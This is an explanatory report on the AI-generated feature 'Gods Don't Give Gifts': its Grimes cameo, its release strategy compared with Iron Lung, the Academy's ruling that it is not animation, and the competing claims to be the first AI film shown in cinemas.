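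### Toys and later songs

In December 2023 Grimes promoted a set of AI plush toys called Gabbo, Grem and Grok (Waite, 2023, *Move over iPad babies*). A company called Curio made them for children to talk to, and Grimes voiced them, according to June's *Grimes Is Making Her Own M3GAN*. This was a riskier use of her voice than a song, because she could not know in advance what the toys would say to a child. In the film, by contrast, she spoke every line herself.

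She returned to the subject of AI on 17 October 2025 with "Artificial Angels", which she sings from the viewpoint of an AI. The song begins and ends with an AI-altered voice whispering about what it feels like "to be hunted by something smarter than you", according to Consequence's *Grimes Reveals New Song "Artificial Angels"*.

In the spring of 2026 she began to promote *Psy Opera*, a concept album about the possibility that AI will drive humanity extinct. She said that she does not use generative AI in her music, according to Stereogum's *Grimes Releases "Accelerando"* (2026). At least one song is an exception. "Deepseek", released on 20 November, contains "opinions and lyrics" from the Chinese chatbot of that name, as Grimes had acknowledged in October. Its first line is "If I were alive, I'd resent you." The altered voice on "Artificial Angels" might be another exception, depending on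 whether changing a recorded voice counts as generating one. Her statement is broadly fair to *Psy Opera* but would be misleading about her whole career.

### Her criticisms of AI

Grimes, usually described as an AI enthusiast, has criticised how people in the field talk. She objects to the phrase "We're building gods" because she thinks it makes humans sound inferior and lets them avoid responsibility for something they made. She also worries that humanity "might really go extinct, for a number of reasons". She is still hopeful about AI, and has said that if people had good relations with it, AI might use human DNA to bring the species back.

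In November 2026 Grimes argued publicly with Elon Musk, her former partner, over Claudia, an AI-generated influencer he was promoting in sexual terms. She said she was a fan of Claudia, which she called "an alien creature", and objected to reducing it to "a sex slave", according to Stereogum's *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026). Her complaint was partly on behalf of the AI, whereas most critics of such characters worry about their effect on real women or on the men who follow them.

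These views are consistent with Grimes taking a part in London's film, a gloomy story about technology. London says that humans in it prosper while their humanity "is fading towards extinction", which is close to the subject of *Psy Opera*. Grimes has not objected to AI-generated pictures as such, either.

But she does care about credit for human work. In October she pointed out that 70 people had spent many months on the trailer for *Psy Opera* and asked others not to diminish their labour, apparently because some viewers had mistaken the trailer for AI work. London makes a similar argument about his crew of about 31. But her trailer employed more than twice as many people as his 107-minute feature, and that difference is a large part of what worries artists about AI films.

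## Getting the film into cinemas and finding an audience

London can publish a short online whenever he likes, but to put a feature in cinemas, he and Fable had to persuade exhibitors, the companies that run cinemas and choose what they show. By 6 December 2026 they had secured one cinema in Los Angeles and, reportedly, promises from some larger chains for January.

### From December to January

In October, AceShowbiz gave the opening date as 4 December, and other reports described a limited release in the United States and the United Kingdom. On 5 November, Takahashi still expected a run in American cinemas to begin on 4 December. By 29 November, the film's official site listed only a Los Angeles engagement for December and a wider release on 22 January 2027, according to Popular AI. The Gossip Goblin page where fans vote for cities gives the same January date for a worldwide release. So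 the makers changed the plan, or at least what they told the public, between 5 and 29 November.

The change may be smaller than it looks. gen-ai.news' *AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026), a summary of an IndieWire report, mentioned Oscar-qualifying screenings as early as 5 November, so the makers already had a small run in mind. Most likely they had hoped to open in several cities, kept the one cinema they needed for the Oscar bid, and postponed the rest of the release by seven weeks.

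Nobody involved seems to have explained the delay. The Academy left the film off its list of eligible animated features on 23 November, which may have contributed if the makers changed the release date after that. The film was ready, since it played in December. Trouble with bookings is a more likely cause. According to Inquisitr, Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that the first phase was to make exhibitors comfortable. A producer with plenty of bookings wouldn't need to say that.

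December is also a hard month for a small film to get screens. On the weekend *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened, the latest *Hunger Games* film was heading for about $21 million in ticket sales, and *Dune: Part Three* was due later in the month. Cinema chains have more screens available in late January, when studios release fewer of their biggest films.

The film's only cinema is the NoHo 7 in North Hollywood, which Popular AI identified from the cinema's listing. It belongs to Laemmle, a small family-owned Los Angeles chain that specialises in independent and foreign films and often hosts qualifying runs. Producers sometimes rent a screen for such a run and keep the ticket money, an arrangement called four-walling. The terms of this booking aren't public, but if Fable rented the screen, the booking isn't evidence that Laemmle expected the film to sell.

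The British release did not happen on 4 December. A worldwide release in January would include Britain, but the promoters don't appear to have named any cinema there. The film would also need a rating from the British Board of Film Classification, because British cinemas normally require one and can't rely on the American R.

Some big American chains have said they will show the film, according to a Hollywood Reporter statement repeated by Inquisitr. Neither the chains' names nor the number of cinemas is public. The release could still be small, because a chain can show a film in hundreds of its cinemas or in only five, and often settles the showtimes only the week before.

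### How AMC turned away an AI short

Cinemas had a recent reason to be careful about showing AI-generated films. In February 2026 AMC, the largest US cinema chain, refused to show *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI-generated science fiction short by Igor Alferov. The short had won the first Frame Forward AI Animated Film Festival, organised by the AI company Modern Uprising Studios. The top prize included a national run in cinemas, according to No Film School's *AMC Just Pulled an AI Short Film from Screens After Backlash*.

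The short was booked through Screenvision Media, which sells the advertising and other material that cinemas play before the trailers. AMC hadn't chosen the short, but it is one of several large chains that use Screenvision's programme. The festival could therefore reach thousands of cinemas without going through the people who normally pick their films.

When the public found out, people online called for a boycott of participating cinemas. One of them called the short "complete garbage", a remark that Blaze Media's *First AI film hits theaters* (2026) put in its headline. Many objections to AI films are really about jobs, and PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026) pointed to unemployment in Los Angeles, quoting the media executive Janice Min on visual effects workers who were posting online that they would soon be homeless.

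AMC said it "was not involved" in creating the short or arranging its run. It added that Screenvision's programme plays in fewer than 30% of AMC's American cinemas, and that none of them would show the short. AMC refused this one booking but did not announce a general rule against AI films. It isn't clear how many of Screenvision's other customers showed the short.

The case is a weaker precedent for London's feature than it first seems. Audiences can't easily avoid a short that plays before the film they paid to see, so people who object to AI have a reason to stay away from the whole cinema. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is shown only to people who buy a ticket for it, so those who object can see another film at the same cinema.

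But AMC gave way quickly. It stood to earn very little from the short and could have lost regular customers over it. A chain considering the feature has to weigh the same risk against expected ticket sales, so London and Fable have to convince it that enough people will come.

### The pitch to exhibitors

Fable presents the film as animation because, Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter, it feels more natural in that category. His message to sceptical exhibitors, quoted by Inquisitr, is that "this is human-made, with a narrative that's human-made and a human team".

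The first half of the pitch is reasonable. Like an animated feature, the film has an invented world and recorded voices, and its crew worked in much the same order as animators do. Schedulers at cinema chains also know how to place an animated film. But the Academy decided in November that this film isn't animation under its rules. Cinemas don't have to use the Academy's definition, but anyone who looks the film up will soon come across the decision. And most animated features in American cinemas are for families, so the label doesn't help much in predicting who would come to an R-rated horror anthology.

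"Human-made" is harder to defend, because software generated every image. "Made by people using AI" would be accurate, but it would draw attention to the use of AI, which Saatchi is trying to get exhibitors to look past.

The pitch is also somewhat at odds with the publicity. The news stories of 5 November presented a landmark AI film, and Cheng wrote that it "fully embraces its AI label", while exhibitors were hearing about animation and a human team. This isn't quite deception, since any exhibitor can read the news and London says he doesn't want to hide the AI. He complains that the subject "sucks all the air out of the room".

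That is probably true, but the AI label that makes exhibitors nervous is also the reason many people have heard of the film. Without AI, this would be an independent science fiction anthology by a first-time feature director, and few national news programmes cover those. London has also said it would be "disingenuous to write it all off" as a stunt, according to gen-ai.news. He is right that a stunt wouldn't need a year of work by a full crew. Still, an exhibitor could believe him about the crew and decide that showing the film isn't worth the complaints.

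### The R rating

The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American studios, runs the US film rating system. A producer pays a fee and submits the film, and a board of parents watches it and votes on a rating. No law requires a rating, so cinemas like the NoHo 7 can show unrated films, but large chains generally avoid them.

AceShowbiz reported the film's R rating on 7 October, almost two months before the opening. If the rating was official by then, it is a small clue that the makers were already preparing for the big chains, and not only for a week in one art-house cinema.

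Some people also call this the first AI film to receive a rating. It may be, because most AI features have gone online or to festivals, where they don't need one. The claim is hard to check because the association's public listings include a film's rating and the reasons for it, but not how its makers produced the pictures. A rating is meant only to inform parents about a film's content, not to judge its quality or endorse the method.

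An R rating could keep away some of London's younger fans, who would need to bring an adult. The promoters let anyone aged 16 or over vote for cities, so some voters would be too young to see the film alone. The effect may be small, though. Cheng notes that younger audiences are strongly resistant to the idea of AI-generated films, so fewer of them might have come anyway.

### The *Iron Lung* model

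Takahashi says the distribution strategy follows that of *Iron Lung*, and Saatchi makes the same comparison. *Iron Lung* is a horror film by Mark Fischbach, an American who became famous on YouTube as Markiplier for his video game commentary. He adapted it from a small independent game about a convict in a submarine on an ocean of blood. Fischbach wrote, directed and starred in the film, and paid its cost of about $3 million himself.

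Most films reach cinemas through a distributor, which books the screens, pays for advertising, collects the money and takes a fee. Cinemas typically keep about half of the ticket price. A distributor also has bargaining power, because a cinema chain that wants its next big film will hesitate to refuse a smaller one. Fischbach had no distributor, so he could keep more of the money but had to find another way to persuade the chains.

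He had planned to open *Iron Lung* in about 60 cinemas, but fans asked their local cinemas to show it, and bookings multiplied as the cinemas saw that tickets would sell. The film opened on 30 January 2026 in about 3,000 cinemas in the United States and Canada and took about $18 million there in its first weekend, six times what it cost. It eventually took more than ten times its budget worldwide.

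Cheng also cites two other YouTube creators who succeeded in cinemas, Curry Barker and Kane Parsons. They are less useful as models for Fable because both had established distributors, Focus Features for Barker's *Obsession* and A24 for Parsons's *Backrooms*. Their films are evidence only that directors from YouTube can attract a cinema audience with a company behind them.

| | *Iron Lung* | *Gods Don't Give Gifts* |
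|---|---|---|
| Director's following | About 38 million YouTube subscribers | More than 1.5 million Instagram followers |
| Director's total views | More than 20 billion on YouTube | "Over a billion", according to Saatchi |
| Budget | About $3 million | Not public |
| Cinemas at first | About 60 planned | One |
| Cinemas at wide release | About 3,000 | Not announced |
| First weekend | About $18 million | No figure published |

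The most obvious problem with the comparison is that Fischbach's following is about 25 times as large as London's by these figures. The figures come from different platforms, and London has followers elsewhere too, but even if his true total were three times as large, Fischbach's would still be more than eight times London's. Saatchi's figure of a billion views is also much higher than the "200M+" in PJ's newsletter, perhaps because London's audience has grown a lot since PJ wrote or because the two counted different platforms.

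The two audiences also have different habits. Many of Fischbach's fans have spent hundreds of hours watching him over more than ten years. Buying a ticket was partly a way to support him, and he appeared in the film himself. London's fans mostly know invented characters from short videos that they can watch free on a phone, and many wouldn't recognize him. They may like the videos just as much, but watching a free video in a feed takes much less commitment than arranging an evening at the cinema.

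*Iron Lung* had a second audience among people who knew the game. London's nearest equivalent to the game is his invented universe, which Camp says fans know as "Niiro Cradle". London may have an advantage here, because he is offering more of what his followers already like, at greater length, whereas Fischbach asked people who knew him for jokes and games to watch a slow, grim film. Inquisitr names Elon Musk and Daniel Kwan, one of the two directors of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, among London's admirers.

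The comparison with Fischbach is weakest on fan requests, where Fable most needs it to hold. His method relied on fans contacting cinemas, and hardly anybody contacted them to object. After *Thanksgiving Day*, an exhibitor can expect messages from both supporters and opponents of an AI film. A hundred requests to show it are less persuasive if a hundred other customers are threatening to go elsewhere.

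### Marketing

The campaign began with the trailer. Saatchi claimed it had 16 million views by early November, and he told Takahashi that it was one of the five most viewed trailers of the year on the X account of Fandango, a company that sells cinema tickets. He also said it was playing in cinemas at the time. Exhibitors have a say in which trailers they show, so if he is right, some of them had already shown AI-generated pictures to paying customers, apparently without a row like the one over *Thanksgiving Day*.

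The next publicity came from Grimes, who has a small part in the film. Takahashi and Cheng both published their articles at 9 a.m. in Los Angeles on 5 November, so the publicists had almost certainly given reporters the news in advance and set a time for publication. Takahashi introduced her as a pop star with more than four billion views and streams. London had paid nothing to use her likeness, and her involvement got the film headlines in the film, music, games and technology press on one morning. Many readers must have first heard of the film that day. It is unclear whether her fans will pay to hear a few minutes of her voice.

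The makers also bought billboard advertising in Times Square in New York, according to gen-ai.news. A brief slot on a digital screen there can cost a few hundred dollars or less, while weeks on a large one can cost tens of thousands, so it is hard to judge the film's budget from the billboards. The only cinema that would show the film in December was about 2,800 miles away, so the billboards were probably meant mainly to produce pictures for social media and to impress exhibitors and Oscar voters.

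A second trailer was out by 4 December, when AceShowbiz reported it along with the January date. The voting page is the part of the campaign closest to Fischbach's method. Fans give their email address, city and country, and in return the promoters offer "a secret sneak peek" from the film, a world map coloured by demand, and a ranking of the fans who have recruited the most voters. The promoters promise to focus first on the cities with the most requests.

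Paramount did something similar in 2009 with the low-budget horror film *Paranormal Activity*, promising a nationwide release if a million people requested it online, which they soon did. For London and Fable, the votes could be useful even if there are far fewer. They show where the fans live, provide a mailing list for selling tickets, and give an exhibitor in, say, Denver some evidence of local demand. But a vote is free and takes a minute, so an exhibitor would be sensible to assume that most voters won't come, and to prefer advance ticket sales as evidence.

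### From followers to tickets

A rough calculation can illustrate, but not forecast, what London's following might be worth. It assumes 1.5 million followers, a $12 ticket and an even split of ticket revenue between the exhibitors and the makers.

*Iron Lung* suggests an upper rate of about 4% for ticket sales as a share of followers. Its first weekend made $18 million, or 1.5 million tickets at $12 each, and Fischbach has 38 million subscribers. London has about 1.5 million Instagram followers in total. The other two rates, 0.5% and 2%, are guesses for a less devoted audience.

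| Tickets as a share of followers | Tickets | Ticket sales | Makers' half | Tickets per cinema if 500 show it | Tickets per cinema if 50 show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7,500 | $90,000 | $45,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 2% | 30,000 | $360,000 | $180,000 | 60 | 600 |
| 4% | 60,000 | $720,000 | $360,000 | 120 | 1,200 |

None of these results would cover the wages. The lower estimate for the crew's work was $855,000, and the makers would have to sell 142,500 tickets to earn that much, equal to 9.5% of the followers. They would have to sell more to pay for advertising. They could also sell the film to a streaming service afterwards, but London's Instagram followers alone are unlikely to make the cinema release profitable.

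The rates already allow for some people who don't subscribe, because the *Iron Lung* figure counts every ticket, including those bought by subscribers' friends and fans of the game. London could do better if the argument about AI attracts many people who have never seen his videos. He could also do worse, because many of his followers around the world won't be near a cinema that shows the film.

The number of cinemas matters almost as much as the number of tickets. Suppose each cinema shows the film four times a day for a week, or 28 times. At the 2% rate, 500 cinemas would have about two people at each showing, and most cinemas would drop the film as soon as they could. Fifty cinemas in the right cities would have about 21 people at each showing, which is respectable for a small film on a weekday and might get it a second week. London and Fable would probably do better to start with a small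 number of cinemas, even if the big chains offered them more, and use the votes to choose the cities.

### Box office so far

No box office figures were public by 6 December, two days after the film opened. Larger distributors report ticket sales to tracking companies every weekend, but filmmakers who release their own film on a single screen often don't.

The amount can't be large. Selling out a 100-seat room four times a day for the whole week would bring the NoHo 7 $33,600, from 2,800 tickets at $12 each. A sold-out week would be encouraging but not very informative, since Los Angeles has more film workers, AI enthusiasts and friends of the production than almost anywhere else, and fans from other cities would have to travel there to see the film. The weekend of 22 to 24 January will be the first real test, and the average per cinema will be more informative than the total.

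## The Oscar bid and the Academy's ruling

Fable entered *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the Oscar for best animated feature, but the Academy's Animation Branch ruled that the film wasn't animation. The branch based its ruling on the phrase "by any human means", which the Academy had added to its definition of animation in 2025.

### What the rules require

The 99th Academy Awards, in 2027, are for films released in 2026. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) set 12 November as the deadline for entering the animated category. Most of the detailed conditions below come from the Academy's (2025) rulebook for the previous awards. The 99th rules define animation in the same words and require the same share of a film to be animated, and they very probably keep the other conditions.

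| Condition | *Gods Don't Give Gifts* |
|---|---|
| A running time of more than 40 minutes | 107 minutes |
| Seven days in a row in one cinema, in one of six US city areas | Booked in Los Angeles for 4 to 10 December |
| At least three showings a day, one starting between 6 and 10 p.m. | Probably met |
| No more than 15% of the film shown earlier outside cinemas | Probably met |
| Entry by 12 November | Met, since the branch ruled on the film |
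| Animation of the main subject or subjects in at least 75% of the running time | Depends on the definition |
| Movement created by human means | Not met, according to the branch |

The qualifying run is meant to limit the Oscars to films that people can pay to see in a cinema, and a week on one screen is enough. The film could open three weeks after the entry deadline because a late release only needs its cinema to confirm in writing, by the deadline, that the run will meet the conditions. If that rule still applies, Fable had booked its week in Los Angeles by 12 November. This is consistent with the makers securing the one cinema they needed and postponing the others.

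The limit on earlier showings matters more to London than to most directors because he normally publishes online. Fifteen per cent of the film's 107 minutes is about 16 minutes. Trailers and clips are well within that, but if London had first posted a story as long as the 20-minute *Patchwright* and then included it whole, the film would have been disqualified.

The definition of animation is harder to apply. Under the rules, an animated film gives its figures "the illusion of life by having movement created for them", and must do so "by any human means". The rules contrast this with live action, where a camera captures the important movement as it happens, and describe animation as "the craft of human creation and manipulation of images". Entrants must also explain how their film qualifies.

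### How AI entered the rules

The Academy's (2024) rules for the 97th awards described animation as a "frame-by-frame technique" and did not mention human means. The new definition came in April 2025, along with the Academy's first general rule on generative AI. According to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, its Science and Technology Council recommended the AI rule. Under this rule, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship".

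Given the timing, the Academy very likely had AI in mind when it added "human" to its definition of animation. Nobody had needed the word to describe drawings, puppets or conventional computer animation. The older wording might not have helped Fable anyway, since a diffusion model works on all the frames of a clip together.

On 1 May 2026 the Academy went further, limiting the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", requiring human authors for screenplays, and reserving the right to ask filmmakers how they had used AI. It did not ban AI-generated films. Binns and Thomas (2026) point out that the Academy left voters to judge whether people had directed the creative work.

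### From the October announcement to the list

Fable's plan became public in October, when Variety reported it along with the trailer. The campaign was to include billboards, advance screenings for Academy members and a release timed for the awards season, according to Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026). There are no public figures for how many members attended the screenings.

The film had almost no chance of a nomination even if the branch accepted it. Animation Branch members are automatically eligible to vote in the category, and members of other branches can vote if they watch enough of the films. Cartoon Contender predicted that animators' hostility to AI would prevent a nomination, particularly against competitors such as *Toy Story 5* and *Wildwood*. But acceptance would have been useful, because the Academy would have recognised AI-generated video as animation. Saatchi,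 who was already pitching the film to cinemas as animation, could have cited the decision.

In late October, Lynette Howell Taylor, the Academy's president, told Variety at the Tokyo film festival that the Oscars would always reward work led by people, according to IT之家's *奥斯卡定调* (2026). This was a discouraging sign for the film's Oscar bid, though she was speaking about AI in general and may not have had this film in mind.

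On 23 November the Academy published its list of eligible films, *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is not among the 38 titles on it. That number was a record, up from the previous high of 35 a year earlier, according to Lang (2026) in *Oscars 2027*.

The film's absence from the Academy's list doesn't prove that the branch rejected it, because a film that nobody entered would also be missing. The evidence for a rejection is a report by the trade publication IndieWire. According to the summary in Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), the branch rejected the film because it did not fit the definition of animation. The Academy's list gives no reasons, but the reported one is plausible because the film seems to meet every other condition.

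The ruling covers only one category, and about 31 people worked on the film, but some headlines overstated the ruling. Martins (2026), in *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar*, describes Hollywood as closing its doors to cinema without human participation.

### Applying the definition to the film

The film easily meets the first part of the definition. Its characters appear to be alive, but no camera recorded them moving, so somebody or something had to create their movement.

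It's less clear who did. London and Batchelor wrote the script, and actors recorded the lines. If the crew used the same method as on *The Patchwright*, it also made a still picture to open each shot and wrote a prompt describing the action. All of this affects the movement, but the video model generates it. If the still shows a woman with her hand near a cup, and the prompt says that she hesitates and then lifts it, the model generates how long she hesitates, how her wrist turns and where she looks.

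The crew then accepts the clip or tries again. This is creative work, similar to a film director choosing among an actor's takes. But choosing a take doesn't make the director its performer, and the crew is likewise judging movement that already exists.

At 24 frames a second, the film has about 154,000 frames. If it has roughly 1,280 shots, the stills that open them make up less than 1% of the frames, and the crew made those stills with AI too. In conventional computer animation, software also fills in many frames, but only between poses that an animator has set.

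The decision depends on the meaning of "by any human means". If the phrase covers any tool that a person chooses to use, a prompt is enough and the film qualifies. If a person has to shape the movement, the film doesn't qualify, because the model generated nearly all of the movement. The branch evidently took the narrower reading. That reading seems better, because a person chooses the tools for every film, so the word "human" would exclude almost nothing on the broader one.

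The 75% requirement couldn't help the film qualify. The crew used the same basic method throughout, so either nearly all of the film counts as animation or none of it does.

### Why *Coyote vs. Acme* qualified

*Coyote vs. Acme* is on the list, although much of it is live action. Will Forte plays a human lawyer who helps the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote sue the company whose products keep failing him. Warner Bros. shelved the finished film in 2023, and Ketchup Entertainment later bought and released it.

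In August the awards site Gold Derby reported that Ketchup would not enter *Coyote vs. Acme* for the animated feature Oscar because it might not contain enough animation. The Academy cleared the film in October. Lang (2026) explains in *‘Coyote Vs. Acme’ Shakes Up Animated Feature Oscar Race* that animation must be present for 75% of the running time but doesn't have to fill the frame. A shot of the coyote beside Forte in a real courtroom therefore counts in full, but a shot of Forte alone doesn't.

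The Academy had applied this rule to other films before. *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On*, which put an animated shell in a real house, received a nomination at the 2023 ceremony. *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs* did not qualify because they had too little animation.

*Coyote vs. Acme* is eligible despite its real actors and sets, while *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which was made without a camera, isn't. The only doubt about *Coyote vs. Acme* was whether it had enough animation. Nobody disputed that animators had made the coyote move. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has no live action, but the branch objected to how its characters were made to move.

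The comparison also suggests that the ruling allows a good deal of AI in this category. If a real courtroom behind the coyote is acceptable, an AI-generated courtroom probably is too. And since a quarter of the running time need not be animated, a film as long as London's could apparently include more than 26 minutes of fully generated shots if animators had created the characters' movement in the rest.

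### Fable's response

Saatchi disagreed with the ruling. He argues that the crew used AI as a creative tool and that it did not completely replace human creativity, according to El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*. This is true of the film as a whole, but a film can have a human script, voices and music and still have characters whose movement came from a model. To meet the definition, Saatchi would need to show that the crew's stills, prompts and choices amount to creating the movement.

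One report said that Fable respected the decision, while others said that it would appeal. The reports of an appeal were right about its plans, but both could be true, since a company can say that it respects a decision and still contest it. Expressing respect is also polite when the same organisation will judge the film in other categories. Cartoon Contender, relying on IndieWire, reported on 23 November that Fable intended to appeal and would continue its campaign in any case. El Khyat also reported the planned appeal three days later, and on 27 November Qué!'s *La primera película hecha con IA generativa se queda sin Oscar* (2026) reported that Fable was already preparing it. These accounts may all come from one or two interviews, so they cannot be treated as three separate confirmations.

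It isn't clear that Fable can formally appeal. The 98th rulebook includes the line "No appeals are permitted", and the 99th probably does too. But the Academy's awards committee kept the power to make decisions to keep categories consistent, so Fable could ask it to reconsider.

Filmmakers have persuaded the Academy to change a decision before. In 2022 the branch rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½*, which used some rotoscoping, a technique in which artists draw over live-action footage. The filmmakers replied that less than 20% of the film used it, and only for the characters' outlines. The Academy reversed the decision, and the film appears in the Academy's *95th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*, but it was not nominated. Linklater's team could point to artists who had drawn the rest of the movement, but Fable has no comparable evidence,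 so its chances look poor.

No result was public by 6 December. On the day the film opened, Inquisitr still described it as ineligible for the animation award.

Fable had good reason to go ahead with the week-long Los Angeles run after the ruling. The other categories require the same run, and under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, a producer who withdrew late or failed to complete it risked disqualification from future awards. Fable also couldn't wait for more favorable rules, because a film has to compete in the year it first qualifies and can't return in a later year once a producer has entered it in any category.

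### The categories still open

The makers also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects, according to El Khyat. The Academy lets animated features compete in other categories, and a film that does not meet the definition of animation is still a feature film.

| Category | Reported entry | Main conditions besides the qualifying run |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Yes | Voters consider how far a human was the creative author |
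| Adapted screenplay | Yes | People must have written the script |
| Visual effects | Yes | The film must reach the final round of effects screenings in January |
| Best picture | No | A separate entry, inclusion standards and a wider release |
| Acting | No | A human must demonstrably have performed the role and consented |
| Original score | No | Entry by 4 November |

The case for the screenplay is the simplest because London and Batchelor wrote it, though the Academy can ask for proof. "Adapted" presumably refers to London's earlier videos set in the same universe. Drawing on those videos doesn't conflict with the limit on online showings, because the makers can borrow characters and ideas without reusing the footage.

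Visual effects is a more natural category for London, who calls his method a new form of CGI. Contenders show voters a three-minute reel of shots before and after the effects work. In most films, the "before" shot shows an empty street or an actor in front of a plain screen. London's crew filmed nothing, so it would have to show stills or rejected clips. Effects artists, some of whom vote on the nominations, also have as much reason as animators to fear the technology.

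The film probably can't qualify for best picture. Under a rule the Academy introduced for films released in 2024, a contender has to play for seven days in ten of the fifty largest American markets within 45 days of opening. The planned wide release, on 22 January, comes 49 days after the opening. For 2024 films, the Academy gave late releases until 24 January, but even a similar extension wouldn't leave seven days.

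Grimes has no realistic chance of an acting nomination. She performed Alda's voice, but a model generated the body, so the role may not count as "demonstrably performed" by a human. The Academy has also never nominated a purely vocal performance for an acting award.

### Whether the ruling was right

The best argument for the ruling is that animation is making things move, and here a model did most of that. Animators spend years learning how weight, hesitation and timing make a drawing or a puppet seem to think. An animation award that didn't depend on this skill would reward design, writing and editing, which already have their own categories. The definition excludes live action for a similar reason, since a camera operator records an actor's movement and doesn't create it.

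Fable also had fair warning, because "human means" had been in the rules since April 2025 and the crew probably began work on the feature around that November. The general AI rule didn't guarantee admission, because it concerns a film's chances of a nomination, and a film must also meet each category's own conditions.

The best argument against the ruling is that the Academy never said how much of the movement a person has to create. The branch accepts films in which computers calculate how cloth, water and crowds move, and has long done so. London's crew planned the action and threw away clips that moved wrongly, so people influenced the movement, if only indirectly. Cartoon Contender had called the definition too vague before the ruling and noted that the category's rules never mention AI. A filmmaker who read that AI tools would neither help nor harm a film's chances could reasonably feel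 misled when the choice of tool made the film ineligible.

Animators decide whether generated video counts as animation, and many of them stand to lose work to it. This doesn't make them wrong, and few other people know the craft well enough to judge, but their stake in the outcome is a good reason to publish an explanation. Consistency is another reason. Short of the Week described AI projects seeking a historic first in the previous year's race for best animated short, which had the same definition of animation. If the branch admitted any short made by London's method, it ought to explain why a feature is different.

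The branch probably applied its definition correctly, because the comparison with cloth and water doesn't extend to the main characters, whom animators still move. The definition's vagueness will matter more for films that divide the work between people and AI differently. If an animator poses a rough digital puppet and AI only paints the finished picture over it, the film should qualify because a person created the movement. If an actor performs on camera and AI turns the recording into a creature, the case is closer to motion capture, which has caused arguments in this category since *The Polar Express* in 2004. Cartoon Contender suggests a fixed limit for AI like the 75% rule for live action. That would be easy to state but hard to measure, since a model and an animator can both contribute to the same second of film.

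## Whether it was the first AI-generated film in US cinemas

In articles announcing Grimes's casting on 5 November, journalists began calling *Gods Don't Give Gifts* a first. They have worded the claim in different ways, and whether it is true depends on the wording.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Takahashi, 5 November | "the first AI film to come to theaters" |
| Stereogum, headline, 5 November | "The First AI Film To Screen In US Theaters" |
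| Cheng, 5 November | "the first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release in the U.S." |
| CBS News, 4 December | "the first-ever major theatrical release of a fully AI feature" |
| The Hollywood Reporter, paraphrased by Inquisitr | As far as anyone can tell, the first major fully AI-generated feature released in US cinemas |

London and Saatchi don't appear to have made the claim publicly in their own words. But Takahashi and Cheng used nearly the same phrase, so it probably came from the film's publicity.

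The claim can be checked against four conditions: AI models generated all the images, the film is a feature (longer than 40 minutes, by the Academy's definition), a US cinema showed it, and the public could buy tickets. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has met all four since 4 December, if its makers are right that every image came from a model. It would not meet a stricter test that also required AI to supply the script, voices and music.

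### Earlier firsts

People had called other films the first of this kind long before London's. In 2024 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, wrote that Quinn Halleck's short *Sigma_001* "could well be called the first fully AI film". Halleck showed the short in Sebastopol, California, and had used AI at every stage of production, though this doesn't mean AI generated every image.

Late that year the television maker TCL showed five AI shorts at the Chinese Theatre in Hollywood. A reporter attended by invitation and described the event in 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies*. More than 50 animators, editors, researchers and others had worked on the shorts over 12 weeks, and people wrote, acted in and scored them. In one, a real actor auditions for a part while software puts his face into famous film scenes. The shorts then went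 to TCL's free streaming channel. They reached a well-known American cinema two years before London did, but they weren't features, at least one included a filmed actor, and the audience seems to have been guests.

Features existed by then too. Hooroo Jackson told James Fletcher of the Australian magazine FilmInk that *Window Seat*, which he made in 2023 on "a hundred-dollar budget", was the first feature with entirely AI-generated video and performances. Jackson's website says that another of his features, *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, had a two-day premiere in July before its streaming release. It isn't clear where the premiere took place, but if it was in an American cinema that sold tickets, Jackson was well ahead of London.

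Another possible predecessor is *Our T2 Remake*, a feature-length parody of *Terminator 2* by about 50 AI artists, which premiered in a Los Angeles cinema in March 2024. The artists worked separately and used different tools, so it is hard to be sure that every image was AI-generated.

Later filmmakers have tended to add adjectives that narrow the claim to be first. The title of a press release on the website of the television station WBOC calls Jackson's *Strings*, made alone for less than $1,000, "the first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film". Tampa Free Press' *The First Realistic AI Film Just Announced Major Distribution Deal* (2026) describes *Moses: Born of Water and Fire*, a 70-minute Bible epic, as the first "realistic" AI film.

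### Where *Hell Grind* played

*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy about four street thieves, one of whom ends up in the underworld. Higgsfield AI, which sells tools for making AI video, produced the film to demonstrate them. Ruimy (2026) reported in *'Hell Grind'* that the company billed it as "the world's first ever AI feature film". *Window Seat* alone makes that claim doubtful.

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal wrongly reported that *Hell Grind* was about to debut at the Cannes Film Festival. A festival spokesperson told Landymore (*Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*) that the film was not in the official programme and that third parties had organised the showing. Higgsfield replied that it had used the Marché du Film, the trade fair that runs alongside the festival. Producers pay to show films to potential buyers there, and nobody selects the films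 for quality.

The two statements are compatible because *Hell Grind* was shown at the market, not in the festival. One of Higgsfield's critics named the venue as the Olympia, an ordinary cinema in the town whose screens the market has long used. *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (JoBlo, 2026) describes an invitation-only market screening, and Bleasdale says in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* that his invitation was for 21 May. There may have been an earlier showing, since *Watch the Trailer for the First All AI Action Fantasy Film* (McNeely, 2026) mentions an industry preview the previous Saturday. A market screening in France doesn't affect a claim about American cinemas.

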